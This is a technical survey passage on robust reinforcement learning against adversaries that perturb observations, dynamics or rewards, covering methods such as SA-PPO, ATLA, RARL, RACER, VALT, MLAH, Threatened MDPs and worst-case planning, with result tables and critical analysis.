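Observation attacks need a different model from the game in which both players see the true state and can change it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) defined one, the state-adversarial MDP, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In true state $s$, the adversary shows the agent a false state $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, usually states close to $s$. The agent chooses its action from $\pi(a|\nu(s))$. The next state depends on that action and the true state $s$, so the adversary affects the environment only by influencing the agent's action.

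In a zero-sum Markov game, one policy can secure the minimax value from every starting state, because the agent can choose its action separately in each state. Under an observation attack, the agent may be unable to tell two states apart and so has to act the same way in both. There may then be no single policy that is best from every starting state.

Suppose a robot is in a left or a right corridor and stays there. Action 1 pays 1 per step in the left corridor, action 2 pays 1 per step in the right one, and the adversary can make either corridor look like the other. Consider agents without memory:

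| Policy | Worst case in left corridor | Worst case in right corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Act on what the sensors show | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No policy is best in both corridors, and no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin-flip policy in both. Zhang and colleagues prove that in a state-adversarial MDP, there may be no deterministic policy that does at least as well as a given random policy from every state, and no policy of either kind that is best from every state. The designer then has to decide which states matter more.

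The analysis assumes that the adversary is stationary, meaning that it always shows the agent the same false state for the same true state. Many attacks in use satisfy this, since they compute the false observation from the current state and a fixed network. If the agent has no memory and a fixed policy, the assumption doesn't understate the worst case, because the attacker's problem is then an ordinary MDP, in which some stationary attack is optimal. If the agent has memory or keeps learning, an attacker that changes its method could do more damage, and the theorems don't cover such an attacker.

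One result concerns policies that change little when the observation changes a little. The most that the worst attack can cost, in any state, is at most

$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\, r_{\max}\, \max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. The total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two action distributions give to any event. As a guarantee, the bound is weak. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the constant is about 19,800 times $r_{\max}$, while no two policies can differ in value by more than 200 times $r_{\max}$. The bound therefore says nothing unless the distance is below about 1%.

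Zhang and colleagues train a robust policy by adding a penalty that grows with the difference between the agent's action distribution at the true state and at the worst nearby false state. They call the method SA-PPO when it uses PPO. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) still uses this penalty.

### Training with a learned attacker

A smooth policy can still perform badly when sensors are unreliable. If a robot's shortest route runs along a cliff edge, it needs a different route, and training with a penalty on abrupt changes in behaviour won't necessarily produce one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains the agent against an attacker that plans ahead.

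Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) updates the attacker and the agent in turn, as RARL does, keeping one fixed while it updates the other. When the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP in which the state is the true state, the action is the false state shown to the agent, and the reward is the negative of the agent's. A standard learning algorithm can therefore train the attacker without access to the agent's network. When the attacker is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable MDP. Memory can help here, so ATLA can give the agent a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

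A small grid with a goal and several traps shows the value of memory. An attacker who could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell repeatedly sent the standard optimal policy into a trap, even though that policy came from an exact table rather than a neural network. A policy with eight memory states earned nearly the full reward under the same attack.

Zhang and colleagues then tested ATLA on four simulated robots. For each training method they trained 21 agents, attacked each one in six ways, and reported the agent with the median robustness. Each cell below gives the average reward without an attack and then under the worst attack.

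| Training method | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| SA-PPO (smoothness penalty) | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA without memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
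| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Memory helped little when agents were trained without an attacker, but ATLA agents with memory did better under attack than those without it on all four robots. Agents trained with a learned attacker, memory and the penalty were the most robust on every robot. On the ant, whose state has 111 dimensions, training against a learned attacker without the penalty made little difference.

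The true state is also available in a simulator, so the agent could learn from it during training. In the ATLA experiments, training the agent on true states instead of false ones made it perform worse. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the agent acts on the false observation during training but updates its value estimates using the true states. Once deployed, it sees only the observation.

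### Why the two sides may never settle

RARL and ATLA both aim for the minimax policy, but in each phase of training the agent learns a best response to the current adversary. The adversary then changes, which changes the agent's MDP. The agent's learning changes the adversary's environment in the same way.

Suppose every phase in the two-box game runs until the learner finds its best response. The agent learns to open box 1, the adversary learns to use box 2, the agent switches to box 2, and so on. Whenever training stops, the agent has a deterministic policy that the next adversary can beat every time.

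Smaller updates don't cure this. Let the agent open box 1 with probability $\frac12 + x$ and the adversary put the reward there with probability $\frac12 + y$. The agent then wins with probability $\frac12 + 2xy$, and updates of size $\eta$ in the direction that helps each player most are

$$x \leftarrow x + 2\eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - 2\eta x$$

The solution is $x = y = 0$, where both players toss a fair coin. With $\eta = 0.05$ and a start at $x = 0.2$, $y = 0$, their distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per update if both update at once. If they take turns, they circle the solution. The agent's probability of opening box 1 then swings between 0.3 and 0.7, completing a cycle about every 63 rounds of updates. An agent whose policy is fixed at either extreme is guaranteed to win only 30% of the time.

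The probability averages one half over a whole cycle, though, so a designer who saved all the policies and drew one at random each round would have the minimax policy. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on online learning methods that guarantee this kind of result for the average. The proof requires exact best responses and a payoff that is concave for one player and convex for the other, and neural networks normally provide neither. Training was still more stable in the experiments, but proving convergence in this setting remains an open problem.

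The trouble also arises in systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the standard test case of control theory. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that RARL can easily destabilise these systems because it greedily updates each side in turn. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* adds that when a system is hard to balance, an adversary learns to topple it more easily than an agent learns to keep it upright.

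### More than one adversary

Even if training converges, a single adversary may represent only a few of the attacks the designer has in mind. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) describe a robot walking east in a wind that may come from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops. Randomisation usually adds independent noise at every step, but then the gusts roughly cancel out. Neither method prepares the robot for a strong, steady wind whose direction it doesn't know in advance.

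One method trains several adversaries from different random starts and draws one for each episode. If the agent adapts too closely to one adversary, another can exploit the weaknesses this creates. Each adversary learns only from its own episodes, so training several takes no more simulation than training one.

To test for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues ran trained agents against adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained against a single adversary scored well against it but very badly against the others, while agents trained against three performed well against all of them. A high reward at the end of adversarial training may therefore only mean that the agent has adapted to the particular adversary it trained against.

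They also tested the agents on eight combinations of friction values that hadn't occurred in training. The table gives average rewards over ten runs.

| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Random masses and frictions | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

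Training against a population of adversaries helped a lot on the hopper, somewhat on the half-cheetah and hardly at all on the ant. In separate hopper tests with milder changes to mass and friction, training against one adversary gave a slightly lower score than training against none (1,094 versus 1,182), which conflicts with the 2017 results. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL owed some of its success to the hand-picked points where its adversary could push.

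The last row shows results for training without an opponent, where the simulator draws a new mass and friction at random for each episode. This method was the best on two robots and by far the worst on the half-cheetah, where the agent learned to do well at low friction by sacrificing performance in all other conditions. Averaging over environments allows this because good results in some can offset poor results in others, whereas an adversary would have chosen the conditions where the agent did poorly.

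### Holding the adversary back

A strong adversary can stop the agent from learning anything, so many later methods start with a weak one. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, control how well the adversary chooses. Their method, QARL, aims for an adversary that plays action $b$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\nu(b|s) \propto \exp\!\big(-J(s,b)/\tau\big)$$

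where $J(s,b)$ is the return the agent can expect after $b$, and $\tau$ is a temperature. At a very high temperature, the adversary acts at random and the agent faces an ordinary learning problem. As the temperature approaches zero, the adversary always picks the most damaging action. QARL lowers the temperature in step with the agent's progress.

A positive temperature adds a bonus for randomness, which can also stop the circling. In the two-box game, the bonus pulls each player towards a fair coin flip between the boxes, so with small updates the circles shrink to the solution. In other games the bonus also shifts the solution, so the temperature must eventually come down.

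Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, hold the adversary back only where the agent is already in trouble. A robot that is about to fall learns little from another push. Their method, RACER, gives the adversary the reward

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\big(r_{\text{agent}} + R(s)\big)$$

where $R(s)$ measures danger, for instance how far the torso has dropped below a safe height. The adversary therefore loses reward for keeping the robot in dangerous states. Its interests are no longer exactly opposed to the agent's, so even perfect training need not lead to the minimax policy of the original game. RACER gives up some of the worst case to get more informative practice.

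RACER also corrects a bias in the value estimates. Its underlying algorithm trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimation. When an adversary makes the two estimates differ widely, the lower one is consistently too low, so RACER penalises large differences. *UACER* (2025) addresses the same instability by using more value networks and accounting for the uncertainty in their estimates.

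To compare methods, Wu and colleagues froze each trained agent and trained a new adversary against it. The average rewards over five runs were:

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 | 153 | 268 | 498 |
| QARL | 254 | 145 | 293 | 498 |
| RACER | 300 | 190 | 310 | 499 |

RACER has the highest average on every task, but results vary widely between runs. On the hopper, its standard deviation is 191, as large as its average, and on the cart and pole the methods are practically tied. QARL, designed to improve on RARL, clearly beats it only on the cheetah. Five runs are too few to confirm differences of this size.

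### Making the adversary cheaper

Training a second player roughly doubles the simulation required. It can also lead to the overfitting seen in the swap test. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) warns that an ATLA agent may adapt to the particular type of attacker it trains with. The paper's attacker learns faster because it first chooses how to change the agent's action, then computes a false observation that causes that change.

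*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* saves effort in another way, by freezing the attacker. The attacker then doesn't change while the agent learns, but the agent practises against only one source of attacks. To compensate, the method adds the smoothness penalty and releases the version of the agent that scores best on a separate set of attacked cases, instead of the one with the highest ordinary reward.

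*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) avoids training the attacker separately. Because the game is zero-sum, the agent's own value estimates also show which false observation would harm the agent most. The paper's method, VALT, computes the attack from these estimates and needs no extra simulation. It can also reuse old experience, which ATLA can't easily do because its attacker has to learn from the agent's current behaviour.

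The table compares ATLA with the better of two VALT variants on each robot. Scores are average rewards under the worst of eight kinds of interference, and M stands for a million simulation steps.

| Robot | ATLA | VALT | Best smoothness penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 3,504 (10M) | 4,647 (1M) | 2,839 (5M) |
| Hopper | 1,806 (10M) | 3,212 (0.5M) | 2,947 (0.5M) |
| Walker | 2,359 (10M) | 4,981 (1.5M) | 5,180 (1.5M) |
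| Ant | 2,408 (20M) | 2,757 (3M) | 3,196 (10M) |

VALT is more robust than ATLA on all four robots and needs between a twentieth and about a seventh of the simulation. But agents trained with only a smoothness penalty and no learned attacker are the most robust on the walker and the ant, so approximating the game more closely doesn't always make an agent more robust. Robust training can also lower the score when nobody attacks. On the half-cheetah, an agent trained in the ordinary way with VALT's underlying algorithm scored 10,985 without an attack and −51 under the worst one, while the VALT agent in the table scored 6,027 without an attack.

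## How can an agent detect interference and adapt to it?

Adversarial training produces one policy, which the agent uses whether or not anyone attacks. This policy can earn much less reward than an ordinary one when nobody attacks, as it did on the half-cheetah. An agent that could recognise interference as it happened could keep its ordinary policy and change its behaviour only when necessary. To do this, it has to keep learning, or at least drawing inferences, after deployment, and its designer has to decide what counts as evidence of an attack.

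### Switching between two policies

*Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (Havens, Jiang and Sarkar, 2018) considers observation attacks that come and go while the agent learns. A single policy trained both with and without attacks settles on a compromise that may suit neither condition. The paper's design, the Meta-Learned Advantage Hierarchy (MLAH), therefore has one sub-policy for normal conditions, another for attacks, and a master policy that decides which one acts.

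The master doesn't look at the observations, which may be false. It watches how far returns depart from expectation, using a quantity called the advantage:

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose an agent balancing a pole values its current state at 10, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If it receives a reward of 1 and reaches another state worth 10, the advantage is $1 + 9 - 10 = 0$, and everything is going as expected. If the next state it observes is worth only 4, the advantage is −5.4. The master receives two such numbers, one from each sub-policy's value estimates, and can smooth them over several recent steps. Learning then proceeds as follows:

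1. At each step, the master reads the two advantages and picks a sub-policy, which chooses the action.
2. After a batch of steps, each sub-policy learns from the steps on which it acted.
3. The master learns from all the steps which choices earned more.

The designer can train the normal sub-policy in advance on experience free of interference, but the sub-policy for attacks has to learn from scratch because nobody knows beforehand what the attack will look like.

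The method relies on the agent receiving its true rewards. Havens and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter only what the agent sees, so the damage still shows up in the returns. To stay hidden, the attacker would have to keep showing false states in which the agent would expect equally poor rewards, and Havens and colleagues argue that this deception would be hard to compute.

### A model of when attacks happen

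To analyse the design, Havens and colleagues model the timing of attacks as a two-state Markov chain. A normal step is followed by another normal step with probability $m$, and an attacked step is followed by a normal step with probability $n$. The long-run share of attacked steps is therefore $(1-m)/(1-m+n)$.

Let $V_0$ be the value the agent would learn if attacks never happened, and $V_1$ the lower value it would learn if they never stopped. A single policy learns a weighted average of the two, which falls short of $V_0$ by

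$$\delta_{\text{single}} = \frac{1-m}{1-m+n}\,(V_0 - V_1)$$

If the agent knows that the current step is normal, the next is an attack with probability only $1-m$, so the shortfall is

$$\delta_{\text{normal}} = (1-m)\,(V_0 - V_1)$$

With $m = 0.9$ and $n = 0.3$, normal periods last 10 steps on average and attacks last 3.3, so a quarter of all steps are under attack. The bias is $0.25(V_0 - V_1)$ for the single policy and $0.10(V_0 - V_1)$ for the normal sub-policy. Havens and colleagues prove that the sub-policy's bias is smaller whenever $n < m$. They use this to argue that, under further conditions, separate policies also have a better lower bound on how much each update improves them.

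Splitting the experience in two doesn't raise the average value by itself. The lemma seems to show a gain because it compares a value for normal steps with an average over all steps. During an attack, the next step is another attack with probability 0.7, so the bias on those steps is 0.70. Normal steps make up three quarters of the total, so the average bias is $0.75 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.70 = 0.25$, the same as without the split. Any gain has to come from the sub-policies behaving differently, which the formulas leave out because they treat $V_0$ and $V_1$ as fixed numbers.

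The condition $n < m$ requires a normal step to be more likely after a normal step than after an attacked one. If $m = n$, knowing whether the current step is under attack doesn't help to predict whether the next one will be. Havens and colleagues describe the condition as normal steps being more common than attacked ones, but it can hold even when most steps are attacked. With $m = 0.5$ and $n = 0.3$, for example, 62.5% of steps are under attack.

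### The cost of noticing late

The master can detect an attack only after the returns have suffered, as Havens and colleagues acknowledge. The two-condition model can put a price on this delay. Suppose that the master always knows what the condition was $k$ steps ago and picks the sub-policy to match. The share of attacked steps among those the normal sub-policy handles is then

$$\frac{1-m}{1-m+n}\,\big[1-(m-n)^k\big]$$

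For $k = 1$ this is $1-m$, as in the lemma. In the example, the bias is 0.10 with a delay of one step, about 0.20 with three and 0.23 with five, which removes nearly all the advantage over a single policy. Slow detection does little harm if attacks last thousands of steps, but a lot if they last three or four.

The chain also makes attacks start and stop at random, whatever the agent does. The adversary is therefore oblivious, and the analysis belongs to the changing-environment model, even though the paper's title refers to adversaries. An adversary that knew about the delay could attack in bursts that end just before the master reacts. The normal sub-policy would then face every attack, and the other sub-policy would take over just as conditions returned to normal.

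The experiments test long attacks that follow no strategy. Havens and colleagues added random noise to the observations, in some cases with a constant shift, and compared MLAH with a single PPO policy. In their main comparison on a pole-balancing task, they replaced the master with an "oracle" that always had correct information about whether an attack was under way. The table shows returns scaled so that 1 is the score without attacks.

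| Average length of attacks and of normal spells | One policy, during training | Two policies, during training | One policy, tested without attacks | Two policies, tested without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps ($m = 0.995$, $n = 0.005$) | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| 2 steps ($m = n = 0.5$) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The last two columns show that attacks during training barely damaged the normal sub-policy, but not how well either agent copes with an attack. In the second row, the agent with two policies scored higher, although the lemma predicts no difference between the agents. The delay formula may explain this, since the oracle has $k = 0$ and so no attacked steps reach the normal sub-policy.

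A learned master has to train at the same time as its sub-policies. It needs good value estimates to recognise an attack, but it gets them only if it sorts the experience correctly. In a test that started with two random sub-policies and alternated attacks of 5,000 steps with pauses of 10,000, the master learned to use different sub-policies in the two conditions, with few exceptions. This shows that detection can work when attacks are long and damaging. On the hopper, even the oracle version performed worse than the single policy under attack, although it performed much better in normal conditions.

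### Predicting the adversary's next move

MLAH estimates whether an attack is under way, but not what the attacker will do next. The Threatened MDP of Gallego and colleagues does the opposite: it takes the adversary's presence for granted and keeps a belief $p(b|s)$ about its next action. The agent stores a value for every combination of state, own action and adversary action. After both have acted, it observes $b$ and updates

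$$Q(s,a,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,b) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_{b'} p(b'|s')\,Q(s',a',b')\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. To choose an action, it averages over its belief and picks the $a$ with the largest $\sum_b p(b|s)\,Q(s,a,b)$, apart from occasional random exploration. What the agent has learned about the game therefore stays separate from what it believes about its opponent. If the opponent changes its habits, the agent can revise the belief and keep the table.

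The simplest way for an agent to form a belief about the adversary's behaviour is to count the adversary's actions. The agent starts with a small pseudo-count for each action, adds 1 to the count of whichever action it observes, and takes each action's share of the total as its probability. This is the standard Bayesian update of a Dirichlet prior.

Plain counts react slowly. If the adversary has repeated one action 100 times and then switches permanently to another, the agent needs about 100 more observations before it considers the new action more likely. Gallego and colleagues therefore multiply all the counts by a forgetting factor $\lambda$ before each addition, so that the belief depends mainly on roughly the last $1/(1-\lambda)$ actions. They set $\lambda$ to 0.8, which corresponds to five actions, and the agent then considers the new action more likely after four observations.

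Forgetting also makes the belief noisier. Against an adversary that randomly takes one action 70% of the time, the estimate with $\lambda = 0.8$ averages 0.7 but has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so it will sometimes favour the wrong action. An agent that remembered everything would hardly ever make that mistake after a few hundred rounds. The right $\lambda$ depends on how often the adversary changes strategy, which the designer usually doesn't know.

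### Reasoning about a reasoning opponent

Counting an adversary's actions assumes that its behaviour follows a stable pattern. An adversary that also learns will adjust to the agent, and level-k reasoning is a way to anticipate this. A level-0 player doesn't reason about its opponent. A level-1 player assumes that its opponent is level-0 and counts that opponent's actions, and a level-2 player assumes that its opponent is level-1.

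A level-2 agent keeps a second table, which estimates what each action is worth to the adversary. It updates this table using the adversary's rewards and a level-1 player's belief about the agent's behaviour. If it can't observe the adversary's rewards, it uses the negative of its own. The agent then uses the table to predict what a level-1 adversary would do next, and this prediction becomes $p(b|s)$ in its own rule. Each further level would need another table.

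Gallego and colleagues tested level-1 agents in repeated games where the players' interests partly overlap. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player always gets a higher reward by defecting, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two plain Q-learners failed to settle. A level-1 agent settled on defection, and once its behaviour was steady, its Q-learning opponent did the same. In the Stag Hunt, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Two Q-learners swung between these outcomes, but a level-1 agent brought both players to cooperation. In Chicken, the level-1 agent reached its preferred outcome, in which it got 1 and its opponent got −2.

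This last result was reversed against a stronger opponent, WoLF-PHC, a learning algorithm that adjusts its policy slowly when it is winning and quickly when it is losing. In Chicken, WoLF-PHC exploited the level-1 agent, but a level-2 agent outperformed WoLF-PHC.

Against Tit for Tat, which copies the agent's previous move, an agent without memory ended up in mutual defection. It learned to cooperate once its state included the previous pair of moves.

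Level-2 reasoning beat the smoothing adversary in the two-box game. It also gave Gallego and colleagues' agent a positive return in the friend-or-foe gridworld with walking, where each step reduces the reward by 1. The plain Q-learner lost even more in this version than in the one without walking.

Level-k reasoning doesn't guarantee an agent any particular result, unlike choosing actions by flipping a fair coin. An agent can predict and beat an opponent that reasons one level below it, but is predictable to one that reasons one level above. Going up a level helps only if the designer has guessed the opponent's level about right.

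### Planning with a belief: the Coin Game

Q-learning needs many trials because it learns values directly from experience. Ružejnikov and Guy (2026), in *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments*, instead give the Threatened MDP a planner. The agent counts the adversary's actions in each state and, if it doesn't know the transition probabilities, counts transitions too. It then treats both estimates as correct and updates its values with

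$$V(s,b) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a,b)\Big[r + \gamma \sum_{b'} p(b'|s')\,V(s',b')\Big]$$

This rule takes the maximum and the average in a different order from Gallego and colleagues' 2018 rule. Suppose the agent will have to guess which of two equally likely actions the adversary is taking, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess. The 2018 rule gives that situation a value of 0.5, because it averages over the adversary's actions before taking the maximum over the agent's replies. Here, $V(s',b')$ already contains the best reply to each $b'$, so the value is 1, as if the agent would see the adversary's move before replying. The agent does average over its belief when it picks its current action, but it overrates future states in which it will have to guess. Its policy may therefore fall short of a best response even if it knows the adversary's rule exactly.

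Ružejnikov and Guy tested the planner in a Coin Game on a 7 × 7 grid. Two players start on opposite sides and move at the same time. A player wins by collecting both coins, and the game is a draw if each gets one. A move succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise goes in one of the other three directions. Winning earns a reward of 5, and each step subtracts 0.1. The learning agents aren't given the coins' locations, but a simple opponent that walks to the nearest coin is.

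The table gives results from the last 100 of 40,000 games, averaged over 1,000 runs. "Dynamics" means the probabilities that moves succeed. The last opponent is a Q-learner that uses the 2018 method.

| What the planner knows at the start | Opponent | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics and opponent's rule | Nearest-coin walker | 18.5% | 11.5% | 70.0% |
| Dynamics only | Nearest-coin walker | 16.8% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
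| Neither | Nearest-coin walker | 5.0% | 16.1% | 78.9% |
| Dynamics only | Plain Q-learner | 40.6% | 1.4% | 58.0% |
| Neither | Plain Q-learner | 26.9% | 4.1% | 69.0% |
| Dynamics only | Threatened-MDP Q-learner | 44.2% | 0.8% | 55.0% |
| Neither | Threatened-MDP Q-learner | 38.2% | 1.7% | 60.2% |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the belief. An agent that had to learn its opponent's habits did almost as well as one that knew them from the start. Learning the dynamics too was much harder, and the planner that had to learn both lost to the simple walker about three times as often as it won. In a variant where players can push each other, the same planner won 29.4% of its games against the plain Q-learner and lost 22.4%.

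The planner's wins over the Q-learners don't show how much modelling the adversary helps, because the planner also benefits from planning. A fairer comparison would use a planner that learns the dynamics but ignores the adversary. Ružejnikov and Guy argue that a plain Q-learner can replace such a planner in the comparison, since both should eventually reach the same policy, but Ružejnikov and Guy also attribute the Q-learners' poor results to slow learning. The Q-learner that modelled its adversary lost to the planner more often than the one that didn't. Its table has an extra dimension to fill, which slows its learning further.

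The planner also assumes that it can see the adversary's action after every step, because it relies on counting those actions. Ružejnikov and Guy note that attackers in many security settings hide their actions, in which case the agent would have to infer them. MLAH avoids this requirement because it needs only the agent's own rewards and value estimates.

The other assumption, quasi-stationarity, is that the adversary's rule is fixed or settles down as play goes on. The counts have no forgetting factor, so each new observation changes the belief less than the one before. This helps two learners to stabilise, but a patient adversary can exploit it, because the longer the adversary has behaved in one way, the longer the agent takes to notice a change. Ružejnikov and Guy leave adding a forgetting factor to future work.

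### Adapting without changing the weights

A neural network can also learn how to weigh old evidence against new. In-context reinforcement learning uses a model, such as a transformer, that chooses each action based on a record of recent states, actions and rewards, called its context. The model's weights stay fixed after training, but its behaviour changes as the record grows.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys such agents in changing environments. If the task never changes, a longer record is usually better. After a change, part of the record describes an environment that no longer exists, so the agent has to work out which entries still help. It can't judge them by age alone, because old entries become useful again if earlier conditions return.

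Run and Ding describe several ways an agent can fail to adapt. The agent may copy actions that earned high rewards before the change, or a long stretch of old experience may outweigh a few new observations. The agent may also forget too much and have to relearn conditions it has met before. Some networks have gates that control how quickly old information fades, and these gates can act as a forgetting factor learned in training.

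The training data affect what the network learns about forgetting. If every training record comes from a task that doesn't change, the network learns that old evidence is always reliable. Run and Ding therefore ask whether the data include cases where useful context becomes misleading, and whether training rewards the model for adapting. They also recommend testing agents on records that mix evidence from before and after a change, whereas many existing tests only present a new task that then stays the same.

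An attacker can also falsify the rewards in the record. This would defeat MLAH too, which relies on unaltered rewards to detect an attack. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained a transformer to withstand such falsification. In their main test, the agent chooses among five options 500 times. Each option gives a noisy reward with an average between 0 and 1. At each step, the attacker has a 40% chance of replacing the reward the agent sees.

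Training is a game in which the transformer works on 200 such problems in parallel, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn to reduce the true reward, with a penalty for large changes, and the transformer learns to identify the best option from the falsified record. Sasnauskas and colleagues then tested the transformer on new problems, against attackers that had trained against a different copy of the model.

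The table shows regret, which is the true reward lost by not always choosing the best option, so lower is better. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167. Thompson sampling is a standard method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the rewards so far. The trimmed-mean method ignores the highest and lowest rewards for each option.

| Method | Attacker trained against this method | Random falsification | No attack |
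|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with adversarial training | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Transformer without it | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Against the attackers that had trained against the robust transformer, the ordinary transformer had a regret of 63.6 and Thompson sampling 106.3. The attack can lower the apparent average of the best option by up to about 1.2 (a shift of 3, applied 40% of the time). This is more than the whole range of true averages, so averaging can't undo it. But the noise in the true rewards has a standard deviation of only 0.3, so a reward that is 3 too low stands out, and a model that has learned the pattern of ordinary problems can learn to discount it. Sasnauskas and colleagues give a similar explanation. The robust transformer lost its advantage when rewards were falsified at random, and did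 worst of the four methods.

Those simple attackers add the same shift to an option's reward every time. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained a reactive attacker, another transformer that receives the agent's past actions and true rewards. Against it, the regret of a model trained only with simple attackers rose to 88.1, about the same as Thompson sampling's 90.2. A model trained with reactive attackers had a regret of only 37.1. However, it did worse than the first model against simple attackers (38.0 compared with 22.8) and when nobody attacked (21.3 compared with 13.8). The agent adapts after deployment, but the designer still has to decide beforehand what kind of attacker to train it against.

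## What if the interference can change only slowly?

An agent that waits for evidence of interference reacts late. If its designer knows how fast conditions can change, the agent can instead calculate how bad they could become and plan for that.

### A worst case that widens with time

Suppose a delivery robot on a wet floor can take a short route or a long one. The short route has a sharp bend four steps ahead. If the friction there is $\mu$, between 0.5 and 1.0, the robot gets round the bend with probability $\mu - 0.1$. Its reward is 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it skids. The long route gives a reward of 6 whatever the friction.

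The friction is 1.0 now. If it changes by at most 0.05 per step, it will be between 0.8 and 1.2 when the robot reaches the bend. Without that limit, an adversary could change it to any value from 0.5 to 1.5 in a single step.

| What the robot assumes | Lowest friction at the bend | Worst-case value of the short route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction stays as it is | 1.0 | 9 | Short |
| Friction changes by at most 0.05 per step | 0.8 | 7 | Short |
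| Friction can take any allowed value at once | 0.5 | 4 | Long |

The last row corresponds to the time-varying robust MDPs that Grand-Clément describes, in which the adversary chooses from the same set at every step. With the speed limit, the set grows with the distance to the bend. If the bend is $n$ steps away, the short route is worth at least $9 - 0.5n$, so the robot prefers it only when the bend is fewer than six steps away. If the bend is ten or more steps away, the friction has time to fall to 0.5 and the speed limit makes no difference.

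### Planning from a snapshot

A general version of this idea comes from Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent knows the current transition probabilities and rewards exactly, but not how they will change. It has a "snapshot" of the environment, like a glider pilot who knows today's air currents but can't predict tomorrow's. The environment obeys two speed limits, which mathematicians call Lipschitz conditions:

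$$W_1\big(P_t(\cdot|s,a),\,P_{t'}(\cdot|s,a)\big) \le L_p\,|t-t'|, \qquad |r_t(s,a,s') - r_{t'}(s,a,s')| \le L_r\,|t-t'|$$

Here $W_1$ is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Moving a probability of 0.2 by three cells takes 0.6 units of work, and moving it by one cell takes 0.2. The total variation distance is 0.2 in both cases. Lecarpentier and Rachelson prefer $W_1$ because it accounts for how far the probability moves.

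Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Tree Search (RATS), chooses each action as follows:

1. The agent takes the current snapshot as its starting point.
2. It builds a tree of possible futures down to a fixed depth. The tree alternates between decision nodes, where the agent picks an action, and chance nodes, where the environment determines the next state.
3. It estimates the values of the states at the bottom of the tree with a rule of thumb, unless the episode ends there.
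4. It works back up the tree. At a chance node $k$ steps ahead, it lowers the expected reward by $k(L_p + L_r)$ and shifts probability towards the worst next state, as far as a budget of $kL_p$ allows. At a decision node, it picks the action with the highest value.
5. It takes the best first action, observes the new state and the new snapshot, and starts again.

The shifted probabilities in step 4 are

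$$\hat P(\cdot|s,a) = (1-\lambda)\,P_{t_0}(\cdot|s,a) + \lambda\, P_{\text{worst}}$$

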